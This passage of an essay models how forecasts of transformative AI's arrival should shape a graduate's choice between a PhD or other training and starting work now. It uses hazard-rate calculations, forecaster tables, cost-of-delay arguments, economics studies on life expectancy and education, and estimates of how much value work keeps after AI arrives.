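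The argument's effect on her choice depends on how she combines expert forecasts. Suppose two advisers each assume a constant hazard, one with a median of three years and the other with a median of 20. To be worthwhile, a five-year PhD must multiply her impact by 3.18 under the first forecast and 1.27 under the second. If she trusts both equally, the required multiplier is 1.41, much closer to the figure for the 20-year forecast, because most of her expected useful years come from futures where that forecast is right. Even if she favours the three-year forecast nine to one, the required multiplier is only 2.07.

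Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He would rather have a community cover every plausible date while its members specialise than ask each person to hedge. That way, those who can achieve something now carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years don't abandon it.

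Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that timeline distributions should be wide but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He believes that work matters more if AI comes soon. He also expects that work aimed at short timelines will usually remain useful if AI takes longer, and that work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes soon. If he is right about the second point, the job is a better choice than the model suggests, because someone who takes it would keep making progress if AI comes late, which is when the PhD is supposed to have the advantage.

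### Current forecasts

Ord broke down the forecasts he discussed by US presidential term, which makes them easy to apply to someone starting a course in January 2027. Two years of training would end with the current term in January 2029, and six years would end with the next term in January 2033. Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Two years of training therefore had a 72% chance of finishing before arrival, and six years had a 37% chance.

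Other forecasters have published only a few points on their curves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with a 20% chance in the first five years and an 80% range of three to 100 years. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released an estimate by its member Brendan Halstead for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. He gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

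Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gives later dates. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. They also report that Metaculus forecasts for general AI have dropped from about 50 years away to about five.

The table assumes a constant hazard rate between the points each forecaster gave, or throughout if the forecaster gave only a median. It measures Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts from spring 2026.

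| Forecast | Milestone | Two years of training finish in time | Six years finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | below 35–65% | lower still |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 52% | 26% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 72% | 37% |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 72% | 38% |
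| Metaculus, early 2026 | General AI | 76% | 44% |
| Ord, spring 2026 | Transformative AI able to take over the world | 91% | 71% |
| Researchers' survey, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 94% | 84% |
| Researchers' survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 99% | 96% |

Forecasts made during 2026 included some probability that the milestone would arrive later that year. If it has not arrived by January 2027, anyone starting then can slightly raise the chances that it won't arrive by a given later date. If 7 of Kokotajlo's 28 percentage points were for 2026, the chances based on his forecast rise to 77% and 40%.

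Training looks better in the full calculation than it does from these percentages alone. If we join the points in Kokotajlo's distribution with straight lines and keep counting the 10% that remains after 2050 until she retires, a five-year PhD needs a multiplier of about 1.6. A constant hazard with a median at the end of 2030 would require 2.4. Kokotajlo's distribution combines a short median with a long tail, and the tail accounts for most of that difference. On Ord's distribution, the PhD needs about 1.3.

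But Kokotajlo's row is already out of date. His median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A much larger change came in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

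Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. They extrapolated from the speed-up in several ways to a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors, including Kokotajlo, now expect this milestone in 2027. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. On those estimates, even a student who starts a one-year master's degree in January 2027 would have only about an even chance of finishing before such AI exists.

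Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the updates went in the right direction but kept his probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He warned equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens in 2027. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took the opposite view from Lifland and colleagues, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

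These findings can both be true, because METR estimated the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, while Naam measured which tasks AI could finish at other companies and had little comparable data from Anthropic. But the November forecasts rely on one estimate with a wide margin of error, and the forecasters could not yet explain why their earlier model had been wrong. The graduate would be rash to ignore the forecasts or to accept them completely.

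She can use the model to combine a short forecast with a longer one. If she assumes a constant hazard of 50% a year, which is near the middle of the November range, a one-year course must double her impact, a two-year course must quadruple it, and a five-year PhD must multiply it by 32. If she is only 90% confident in that forecast and gives the other 10% to a constant hazard with a 20-year median, the required multipliers drop to 1.28 for the one-year course, 1.51 for the two-year course and 1.98 for the PhD. With only 1% on the slower forecast, the PhD must multiply her impact by 7.6.

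A small chance that the alarming forecast is wrong can determine the answer, and nobody can say precisely whether that chance is 1% or 10%. We should therefore not put much faith in a multiplier of 1.98 obtained this way. Betting on that chance is also risky, because at 90% confidence in the forecast, she has an 89% chance of seeing transformative AI arrive before she finishes the PhD. Short courses are safer, since their multipliers change much less when her confidence does.

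The AI Futures Project's numbers need one more adjustment before the graduate can use them. Its forecasts since August assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. She needs a probability that accounts for a slowdown by governments or companies, which may well happen. If she sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past 2033, Halstead's 52% and 26% become 66% and 48%. The second figure nearly doubles, so for long training, her expectations about AI policy may matter as much as her expectations about the technology.

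### Which milestone counts

Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's rows are almost identical, but their timelines differ. Greenblatt was forecasting the automation of AI research, which would probably come before Kokotajlo's milestone, AI that matches top experts at everything. Greenblatt's dates for that milestone would presumably be later. A forecaster can also have a shorter timeline than someone else for one milestone and a longer one for the next. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers, he reported views close to Lifland's, with a shorter timeline to the Automated Coder and a longer one to AI that beats top experts.

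For the career decision, the right milestone is the point after which her work stops making a difference. Ord chose AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress, because he thinks the problem of controlling it must be solved by then. One critic replied that people will argue for years about whether AI could take over from humanity, just as they argue about whether AGI already exists. Ord accepted that his threshold was vague but thought a precise one would be less useful. For example, a forecast for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. The forecaster would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline she cares about. Ord's reply is convincing for planning, though a vague threshold makes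 forecasts harder to compare and score.

Choosing a later milestone lowers the discount, but by less than one might expect. Suppose the graduate assumes a constant hazard rate for automated AI research, with a median of five years, and expects takeover-capable AI to follow after a fixed gap.

| Gap before takeover-capable AI | Five-year PhD finishes before it | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|
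| None | 50% | 2.01 |
| 1 year | 57% | 1.99 |
| 3 years | 76% | 1.88 |
| 10 years | 100% | 1.41 |

A gap of three years raises her chance of finishing in time from 50% to 76%, but the multiplier barely changes because the job also gains three more years of useful work, and gains them for certain. Only a long gap makes a large difference, and forecasters disagree about how long it will be. Halstead capped the time from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at two, five or ten years in some of his simulations and left it uncapped in others. Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to learn to do senior jobs well, depending on the job.

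The choice of milestone makes little difference at the far end of the range. The survey's two medians are 69 years apart, but with a constant hazard, moving from the earlier to the later lowers the multiplier for a five-year PhD only from 1.24 to 1.17, because most of the extra decades fall after the student retires.

The relevant milestone also depends on the work she is training for. If she wants to run technical safety experiments that an automated researcher could do better and more cheaply, the relevant milestone is the automation of AI research, which is close on most of the 2026 forecasts. If she wants to advise a government on how to respond to AI, she may be most useful in the years between that milestone and the point when people can no longer change course. She could therefore reasonably turn down a PhD in machine learning but accept one in public policy, without changing her beliefs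 about AI.

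## How the speed of skill growth changes the result

So far the graduate's output has changed only once, from 1 unit a year to m when she finishes the PhD. In most careers, output rises for many years no matter how a person starts. If transformative AI arrives early, someone who expects to do her best work late in her career loses more than someone who works equally well every year. She can also lose more by starting late.

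### The cost of a one-year delay

Let a(t) again be her impact in the year that begins t years from now if she starts at once, but let it rise with experience. If she starts a year late, she does her first year's work in the second year, her second year's work in the third, and so on. She still retires at the same time, so she never does the work of her fortieth year, which would have been her best.

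Every other year of work happens a year later, so its weight falls from S(t) to S(t+1). That fall equals h(t) × S(t), where h(t) is the hazard in that year. Dividing the total loss by her expected impact E gives the cost of the delay as a share of her career:

cost = h(0) × w(0) + h(1) × w(1) + … + h(38) × w(38) + w(39)

Here w(t) = S(t) × a(t) / E is the share of her expected impact that comes from year t. The loss is the average yearly hazard over her career, weighted by w(t), plus the share of expected impact she loses with the final year.

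If her output is flat and the median time until transformative AI is ten years, delaying by a year reduces her expected impact by 7.1%, and the loss of the final year accounts for only half a percentage point of that. A year of training would have to raise her impact by 7.7% to offset the delay. Without AI, the reduction would be 2.5%, all of it from losing the final year.

### Why two estimates for policy careers differ

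In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, the EA Forum user tlevin (2022) gave a much higher estimate for policy careers, where one year of delay would lose 10–20% of lifetime impact. The estimate assumed that AI would arrive in roughly 20 years and that a person would win about four promotions by then, each tripling their impact. It appeared in a footnote about whether to spend a year on community-building (drawing other people into the field). There, tlevin argued that this year may take away the last year of a policy career rather than the first.

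Four promotions make five levels, with impacts of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. If each level lasts four years, the career yields 4 × 121 = 484 units. The hazard is zero until the known date, so a delay loses only the final year's 81 units, or 17% of the total. If the promotions come every three years, she spends eight years at the top and the loss is 10.5%. If her impact rises smoothly to the same peak, the loss is 20%.

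Todd replied under the post two days later. He objected that 20 years was most people's median, not a certain date. AI might well come in the second half of a career, when people are most productive, so those years add a lot to the expected total. His model used a 5% annual hazard and impact that grew by 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level, and it gave a loss of 6.6%. On these assumptions, a 40-year career gives 6.8%, and a career of 41 or 42 years gives about 6.6%.

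Applying Todd's growth curve to a 20-year career with a known end gives a loss of 17.5%, close to tlevin's figure. The two therefore barely disagree about how careers grow, and almost all of the gap between their estimates comes from tlevin treating the arrival date as certain. In a 41-year career with Todd's 5% annual hazard, AI has a 64% chance of arriving within 20 years, but about 64% of expected impact comes from the years after that.

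The peak of 100 times has little effect on the result. Lowering it to ten times reduces the loss from a year's delay from 6.7% to 6.0%, and with no growth at all the loss is 5.7%. When the hazard is the same every year, its average doesn't depend on when the impact occurs, so steeper growth only increases the impact lost with the final year. Anyone who finds Todd's curve too optimistic can therefore still use his conclusion that a year's delay is worth taking if it raises later productivity by about 7% or helps a person find a path that is 7% better.

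tlevin accepted the correction but thought that a constant hazard was too simple. If the risk is low for a decade and then rises, the model discounts work in the next ten years too heavily. Todd tried a hazard of 2% for ten years and 7% after that, and the cost rose to about 8%. This may look odd, since AI is now less likely to arrive in the first 20 years. The table shows the costs for a 41-year career, with and without growth.

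| Impact over the career | Cost of a year's delay, 5% hazard throughout | Cost, 2% for ten years and then 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Grows 30% a year up to 100 times | 6.7% | 7.9% |

If output stays flat, the safe first decade contributes 47% of expected impact, which lowers the average hazard. With Todd's growth, that decade contributes only 5%. Nearly all of the impact then comes in the later years, when the hazard is 7%, and a delay pushes it further into that period.

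Todd's calculation covers only the policy side of the choice. A lower hazard in the next decade also makes it more likely that new recruits will have time to do useful research. Todd advised using a separate discount rate for that, since it depends on how fast the field grows. In May 2023, tlevin added a note withdrawing the post's main conclusion because governance now seemed more tractable and technical research less so, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

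### Which years the training replaces

These estimated losses assume that she starts at the bottom after the delay. In the discussion under *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Lawsen argued that a PhD is more like cutting off the most junior years of a career than like delaying every year of it. If he is right, someone who finishes a five-year PhD enters at about the level she would have reached after five years in the job, so she gives up her five least productive years.

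When skills grow quickly, the result depends heavily on how much experience the PhD counts as. With Todd's growth curve and a 5% hazard, five years of pure delay reduce her expected impact by 30%, so the training would have to make her 43% more effective at every later stage to make up for the loss. She loses 19% and needs a gain of 24% if the PhD counts as two years of experience, but loses only 1.1% if it counts as five.

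How much a PhD counts depends on the employer. A research organisation may well treat a new PhD graduate as someone with five years of research experience. A government department may give her a higher starting grade, but she will not know the officials or procedures that her contemporaries have had five years to learn. She could ask the organisations where she hopes to work what grade recent PhD graduates started at, which would be more informative than another month of reading about AI timelines.

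Growth on the job can also eliminate her skill premium. Suppose the PhD lets her work at 2 units a year, while the job keeps her at 1 unit until experience brings her up to 2. With a ten-year median for AI's arrival, the PhD is worth 19.3 expected units. The job is worth 14.0 if she never catches up, but 20.5 if she does so after ten years. The PhD is worth more only if catching up would take nearly 13 years or longer, compared with ten years without AI. The chance of an early arrival weakens the case for the PhD here because the premium is largest just after graduation, and AI may arrive before she graduates.

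So five years of training is not justified just because it would double the graduate's impact. She also needs to know how good she would have become in the same five years at work, and how long the difference would last.

### When to stop training

The graduate doesn't have to choose between no training and five years of it. Suppose that she can stop after any year, and that each year of training raises her impact by less than the one before. If she trains for another year, she gives up a year of work at her current level. In return, she does all of her later work at a higher level. The extra year is worth it if

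proportional gain > 1 / N

where N is the number of useful years she can expect after the extra year, judged from its start. With a constant hazard h and no retirement, 1/N equals h / (1 − h). The gain must therefore exceed 14.9% with a five-year median, 7.2% with a ten-year median and 3.5% with a 20-year median.

Now suppose successive years of training add 30%, 20%, 13%, 9%, 6% and 4%. With a five-year median, she should stop after two years, because the third adds only 13%. With a ten-year median, she should stop after four. With a 20-year median, she should complete all six but not a seventh, which would add less than 3% if the pattern continued.

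Five years of this training multiply her impact by 2.04, so it is close to the PhD with m = 2. The next table shows her expected units over 40 years, with retirement included again.

| Years of training | Impact per year afterwards | Five-year median | Ten-year median | 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.7 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 8.7 | 16.9 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 1.56 | **9.1** | 18.8 | 31.3 |
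| 3 | 1.76 | 8.9 | 19.7 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 8.5 | **20.0** | 35.0 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 7.8 | 19.6 | **35.3** |
| 6 | 2.12 | 7.1 | 18.9 | 35.0 |

Retirement changes only the last column, where the best length falls from six years to five. Near the best length, a year more or less makes little difference. With a ten-year median, three, four and five years of training give results within 2% of one another. The early years matter much more, as two years of training achieve about 80% of what training can add. If the graduate can get most of a PhD's useful skills from a two-year master's degree, she should probably take the master's unless her timelines are long.

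The rule can mislead her when the gains don't fall steadily. In the college estimate mentioned earlier, the final year raises earnings by about 30% and each of the three before it by about 6%. With a ten-year median, the first year's 6% falls short of the bar, so she would never enrol if she applied the rule one year at a time. But the four years together multiply her earnings by 1.55, and she needs only 1.35 to justify four years of training. When most of the value comes with the certificate, she has to judge the whole course at once. With a five-year median she would need 1.75, so she shouldn't start. But if she had already finished three years, she should stay, because the last year adds about 30% and needs to add only 15%.

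The best time to train can also come later. Suppose a graduate sees a 20% hazard in each of the next five years and none afterwards. A one-year course that adds 5% isn't worth taking today, because she can expect only about 14 useful years after it and needs a gain of 7.2%. If AI has not arrived after five years, she can expect 34 useful years after the course and a gain of 3% is enough, so she should take the job now and study later.

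### A PhD as partly direct work

A student who produces half of what she could in a job needs only half the gain from each year of training to make that year worthwhile, so she should also train for longer. If we ignore retirement, the best length of training on the schedule above rises from two years to four with a five-year median, and from four to six with a ten-year median.

The same change makes a fixed five-year PhD worthwhile for many people with short timelines. With a five-year median timeline, producing half a unit a year during the PhD lowers the required gain from 101% to 50%.

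Assuming half a unit of output every year is still too simple. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* notes that the first year or two of an American PhD often consists largely of classes. Suppose the graduate produces nothing for two years, half a unit in the third, and a full unit in each of the last two. Her total is the same 2.5 units, but it comes later. This raises the required gain only from 23% to 25% with a ten-year median, but from 50% to 59% with a five-year median.

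A new employee also has to learn. If the job yields only half a unit a year for its first two years, the gain she needs from this PhD falls to 15% with a ten-year median. This is almost exactly the gain needed by a student who produces nothing during the PhD and expects no AI, so the two modest corrections to the example together cancel the effect of a ten-year median.

The corrections depend on the student doing relevant research. Lawsen warned that academics find it harder than people in industry to work on the most advanced models, which matters more if transformative AI comes soon, because methods close to current ones would then probably be enough to build it. He also warned that a student may not be free to choose a topic relevant to AI safety. The supervisor and the size of the research group also matter. A student who spends five years on an unrelated topic should enter zero in the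 model, however many papers she publishes.

One commenter on the post had skipped a PhD, partly because industry paid better, and worked as an independent researcher. He could choose to learn only the skills he thought useful for AI safety, and thought skipping the PhD had been worth it. But he found it hard to learn rigour and to publish without academic colleagues, and worried that his lack of credentials would hinder some of his plans.

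### How quickly people become useful

The schedule of 30%, 20% and so on is invented, and there is little evidence for a better one. Nobody quoted here measured the same people's usefulness before and after training. The available evidence is mostly the opinion of people in the field.

The lowest estimates are for getting started. tlevin's post has an appendix by Aaron Scher, who called his view "highly non-expert". He suggested six hours on an open research problem as a test of interest, 20 to 150 hours on the basics of AI alignment, and then at least eight hours summarising papers and another eight on the plans of leading researchers. This adds up to between one and a little over four weeks of full-time study. He put only question marks for the next step, original research.

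In the model, a month of study has to raise her impact by only about 0.6% to be worthwhile with a ten-year median, and by 1.2% with a five-year median. Even at a hazard of 50% a year, in line with the most alarming recent forecasts, the required gain is about 6%. Someone new to AI safety would very likely gain more than that from a month of study.

Estimates of how long it takes to become good at research range from months to several years. Kidd thought that a PhD in a top lab probably makes most people much better at some aspects of research. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* replied that people tend to overestimate how many years of research experience they need to contribute. The commenter said that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI, and that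 several respected senior researchers had only a few years of research experience. The commenter thought people also overestimate how long it takes to become an expert in a narrow subject such as information security or the governance of computing power.

These examples come from people who succeeded and were noticed. Like Ziegler's six weeks of study, they show that a quick start is possible, but not how many people studied for a year without success. They also suggest that the answer depends mainly on what a person already knows. A programmer who needs only a few months of machine learning can go straight to work on almost any timeline, while a philosophy graduate who has never written code may face several years of gains above the bar.

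In policy, credentials and contacts may matter more than technical knowledge. Locke_USA, a commenter who had worked in policy for more than three years, told tlevin that a formal qualification such as a graduate degree in computer science can help a policy career, but that three months of private study would not help much and could hurt if it left a strange gap on a CV. Locke_USA had never needed in that time to judge personally whether a piece of AI safety research was useful, and would have asked three to five trusted people if the need had arisen.

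Locke_USA guessed that about a quarter of people in AI policy should spend significant time on technical safety research, preferably after finding out whether their job calls for it. tlevin partly agreed but replied that a policy professional still has to judge whose advice to trust. On either view, the stopping rule works badly for policy careers, because short courses may add almost nothing, a degree may add a lot, and much of the growth in skill can only happen inside government.

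### Do people train less when they expect less time?

Economists have studied the stopping problem for decades, with death or retirement in place of AI. In Yoram Ben-Porath's 1967 model, a person divides each year between earning and learning. Learning has diminishing returns, and a new skill is worth less when fewer years remain to use it. People therefore study full-time when young, then part-time for a while, and hardly at all near retirement. The graduate's rule is a cruder version in which she either studies or works. She could do better by mixing the two, for example by taking evening courses if her job leaves her the energy.

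The prediction that matters here is that people invest less in skills when they expect to have less time to use them. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, tested it with a sudden fall in deaths from childbirth in Sri Lanka. In their model, each year of schooling raises earnings by a fraction γ, the interest rate is δ, and the only cost of school is the income a pupil gives up. A girl dies in childbirth at age τ with probability q, and otherwise lives to age T. The best length of schooling, s, then satisfies

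((γ − δ) / γ) × e^(−δs) = q × e^(−δτ) + (1 − q) × e^(−δT)

A higher risk of early death makes the right-hand side larger, so s has to be smaller. This calculation is similar to the graduate's, except that the risk of death comes at one known age and each year of school brings the same proportional gain.

Between 1946 and 1953, maternal deaths in Sri Lanka fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 births. Women had about five children each, so their lifetime risk at the old rate was around 9%. The government had opened free clinics, trained midwives, bought ambulances and sprayed against malaria. Maternal deaths fell much more in some of the 19 districts than in others, so Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney could test whether girls' education rose more, relative to boys', in the districts with the largest falls. Boys were a natural comparison group because they shared the girls' schools and economy but couldn't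 die in childbirth.

The fall in maternal deaths added 1.5 years, or 4.1%, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. Among girls young enough to respond, it raised literacy by one percentage point, or 2.5%, and schooling by 0.17 years, or 4%. Each 1% of extra life expectancy therefore led to 0.6% to 1% more education. Maternal mortality is better than most diseases for measuring this effect, because it kills people after they leave school and doesn't make pupils ill. The estimates depend on two assumptions: that families noticed the change, which seems likely because the risk was large and visible, and that teaching girls more had little effect on their brothers.

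*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had started with the same risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system. Those who turned out to carry the mutation completed less education and less job training than those who did not. A 1% fall in life expectancy was associated with a fall of about 1% in college attendance.

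The comparison is neat because inheritance is random, but carriers may differ from non-carriers in more than their expectations. According to *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families*, a study based on the Enroll-HD project, movement symptoms typically begin between ages 30 and 50, and changes in thinking and mood can come one to two decades earlier. Some carriers may therefore have left college because they were already unwell. The study's main finding, that educational attainment is higher in Huntington families, does not contradict Oster and colleagues, because they compared people who all had the same risk to begin with.

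If the graduate's median falls from 20 years to ten, her expected useful years fall from 22.0 to 14.0, or 36%. Responses of the size found in these studies would cut her training by 22% to 36%. The stopping rule with retirement cuts it from five years to four, or 20%. The two results are close, but the comparison extrapolates far beyond the data. In Sri Lanka the change was 4% and mostly affected whether girls learned to read. The studies also describe what people did, which doesn't settle what the graduate should do. They are useful to her because the theory behind her rule passed two tests where people had a lot at stake.

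Bleakley's *Longevity, Education, and Income* treats death as a tax on investment in skills, and measures how much people gain by getting more education when that tax falls. The graduate can do the same calculation for her own training. Without AI, her best plan is six years of training, which yields 72 units. With a ten-year median, her best plan is four years, which yields 20. Almost all of that loss comes from AI itself, and she can't avoid it by changing her studies. If she trained for five years instead of four, she would lose less than 2% more. With a five-year median, training for five years would yield 14% less than the best plan, so people with very short timelines gain most from getting the length right.

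### Training a whole field

Like the graduate, a group of people can use its money and labour now or build up more for later. Michael Dickens modelled this choice for money in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, while the rest earns a return. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe, so Dickens gave each a log-normal distribution. In the model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have paid for enough research. Otherwise, the donors can enjoy their remaining money.

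Shorter timelines called for faster spending, but the effect was smaller than one might guess. With a median AGI timeline of ten years, the best plan was to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI had not arrived. With a median around 2050, which matched surveys of AI researchers at the time, spending peaked at 3% a year. With a median a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

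The low rates depend partly on leftover money still being useful after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft, where it had no value after that point, the model spent far more each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. He built the model to check whether the intuition that short timelines call for urgency held up mathematically, and did not believe the model was correct.

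A commenter asked about labour, which seemed scarcer than money. People can't store their working hours, but they can use them to recruit and train others, and Dickens agreed that this resembles investment. He assumed the field had 1% of the labour it needed, capacity-building returned 20% a year, and the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the model allocated all labour to capacity-building until 2050, and after that about 30% of each decade's labour to research.

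This version assumes that researchers are no longer available after the decade in which they do research. When Dickens instead let them continue from decade to decade, apart from 3% a year who retired or quit, the recommended plan still began with three decades of pure capacity-building. It then put about 30% of labour per decade into research until 2080, before returning almost entirely to capacity-building. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, and the return to capacity-building is especially hard to believe.

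The graduate's rule explains why building does so well. A steady return of 20% a year exceeds the loss from delay for any constant hazard with a median above 3.8 years. Because the return never falls, there is no reason to stop building until the danger is close. Her own training can't sustain that return, because the sixth year of a course teaches her much less than the first. A field can keep up a high return for longer by finding new people, though hardly for 30 years, and only if its recruits eventually do the research.

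The median AGI date of 2050 matters as much as the 20% growth rate. A field that starts with 1% of the labour it needs and grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to reach 100%, so it would have enough time if AGI arrived in 2050. If AGI arrived in ten years, the field would reach only about 6%, and everyone who had spent the decade recruiting would have produced no research.

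## How much impact remains possible after arrival

The calculations so far assign no value to anything the graduate does after transformative AI arrives. Lawsen made this assumption in his calculation with the Metaculus forecast, but he doubted it even then. In the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, he added that work after AGI is especially likely to keep some value under Metaculus's definition of AGI. Ord expects AI to disrupt plans that come to fruition after his threshold, but a disrupted plan can still have some value.

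### Giving later years some credit

In the year that begins t years from now, there is a chance S(t) that AI has not arrived, and her work counts in full. There is a chance 1 − S(t) that it has, and her work counts for r, the residual value, instead of 1. So the weight on that year is

S(t) + r × (1 − S(t))

For the author who saw a one-in-five chance that AI would arrive before his book had any effect, the book keeps 80% of its expected value if r = 0 and 85% (0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) if r = 0.25.

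For a career, we add up these weights over all the working years. Since the value of her work now changes at the moment of arrival, it is simplest to count right up to that moment, which gives slightly fewer useful years than the yearly sums. With a constant hazard and a five-year median, the graduate can expect 7.2 of her 40 years to fall before arrival and 32.8 after it. If she does the PhD first, 3.6 of her 35 working years fall before arrival and 31.4 after. The break-even multiplier is therefore

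m* = (7.2 + 32.8r) / (3.6 + 31.4r)

At r = 0, the break-even multiplier m is 2.0, as before. At r = 0.1, the job is worth 10.5 units and the PhD is worth 6.7m units, so m falls to 1.56. At r = 0.25, m is 1.35.

| Residual value, r | Five-year median | Ten-year median | 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| 0.05 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
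| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

A small r makes a big difference to someone with short timelines, because most of her career comes after arrival. Once r reaches 0.5, it hardly matters whether her median estimate for arrival is five years or 20.

She should be wary of how much even a small r can add to the PhD's value. If her work keeps a tenth of its value after transformative AI arrives (r = 0.1) and the median arrival is five years away, nearly half of the PhD's value comes from work she does after arrival, some of it decades later. Anyone who picks a value for r also has to decide how long it applies. If her work becomes worthless ten years after arrival, the multiplier is 1.85 instead of 1.56.

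### Whether the training still helps

The formula also assumes that a PhD which doubles her impact before arrival still doubles it afterwards. That is a separate claim from saying that people can still do useful work. Suppose people can, but AI has made trained and untrained people equally good at it, so that she produces 0.1 units a year after arrival whichever plan she chose. The job is still worth 7.19 + 3.28 = 10.47 units. The PhD is now worth 3.58m + 3.14, because m no longer multiplies the years after arrival. The two are equal when

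m* = (10.47 − 3.14) / 3.58 = 2.05

This is slightly worse for the PhD than if work after arrival were worth nothing. The extra 0.04 in the multiplier comes from futures in which AI arrives while she is still studying, when the job would already let her do some of the remaining useful work. If she could leave the PhD on the day AI arrived and be as useful as anyone else, the multiplier would be 2.01 again.

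Someone considering a PhD for its impact after AGI needs an argument that the degree will make her matter more. An argument that people will still matter after AGI gives her no reason to do one.

Part of the skill premium may survive. If q is the share that does, a trained person produces r × (1 + q(m − 1)) units a year after arrival, and the gain she needs from the PhD is

m* − 1 = (3.6 + 1.4r) / (3.6 + 31.4 × r × q)

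The numerator is what she gives up during five years of training, and the denominator is the number of useful years in which the premium counts. With r = 0.1 and half the premium surviving, she needs a multiplier of 1.73. The denominator multiplies r by q, so a high value for one can't make up for a zero in the other.

One reason to expect q to be low is that an AI that understands a field better than any professor can explain it to whoever asks, which narrows the gap between people who studied it and people who didn't. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a reason to expect q to be high for some kinds of knowledge. If people stay in control, they will make hugely important decisions partly on the basis of what they already know and believe, and they may not be able to update fast enough once events speed up. How well they keep up could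 depend on whether they have already learned the background. This argument applies more to someone who advises ministers than to someone who runs experiments.

In *How not to lose your job to AI*, 80,000 Hours expects skills to gain value when they are hard for AI, complement its use, produce things society could use far more of, and are hard for other people to learn. Skills that are hard to learn usually take a long time to learn, but the guide also recommends avoiding long training periods. A person can follow both pieces of advice only by learning the skill on the job.

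### When nothing is left to do

The simplest reason to set r near zero is that arrival may kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Greg Colbourn defended this view in a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. He objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume somebody can align or control a superintelligence, and said he knew of no sound argument that anyone can. He thought AI takeover was the default outcome, so it "trumps all the others" on their list of challenges.

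Optimists can also conclude that the graduate's work after arrival will add almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common view on which everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. On this view, people either fail at alignment and lose control for good, or succeed and use superintelligence to solve their other problems. They wrote their paper to argue against this view, but they accept part of it. For example, they see little point in searching by hand for new drugs today if AI will soon do it far better.

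Even a strong belief in catastrophe doesn't bring r to zero. Expected impact is linear in r, so she can average r over the outcomes she considers possible. If she is 90% sure that arrival will end in catastrophe, and expects her work to keep half its value otherwise, then r is 0.05. If her skill premium also survives, an r of 0.05 lowers the multiplier from 2.01 to 1.71. For the multiplier to stay near 2, she has to believe that her work or her training would count for very little even if things went well.

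### A transition that takes decades

People disagree about how quickly very capable AI would change the world. Cotra, one of the three forecasters Ord compared, told 80,000 Hours that some people worry it will overturn society within five years, one year, or a week. Others think it would take 50 or 100 years to spread through the economy if nobody sped it up.

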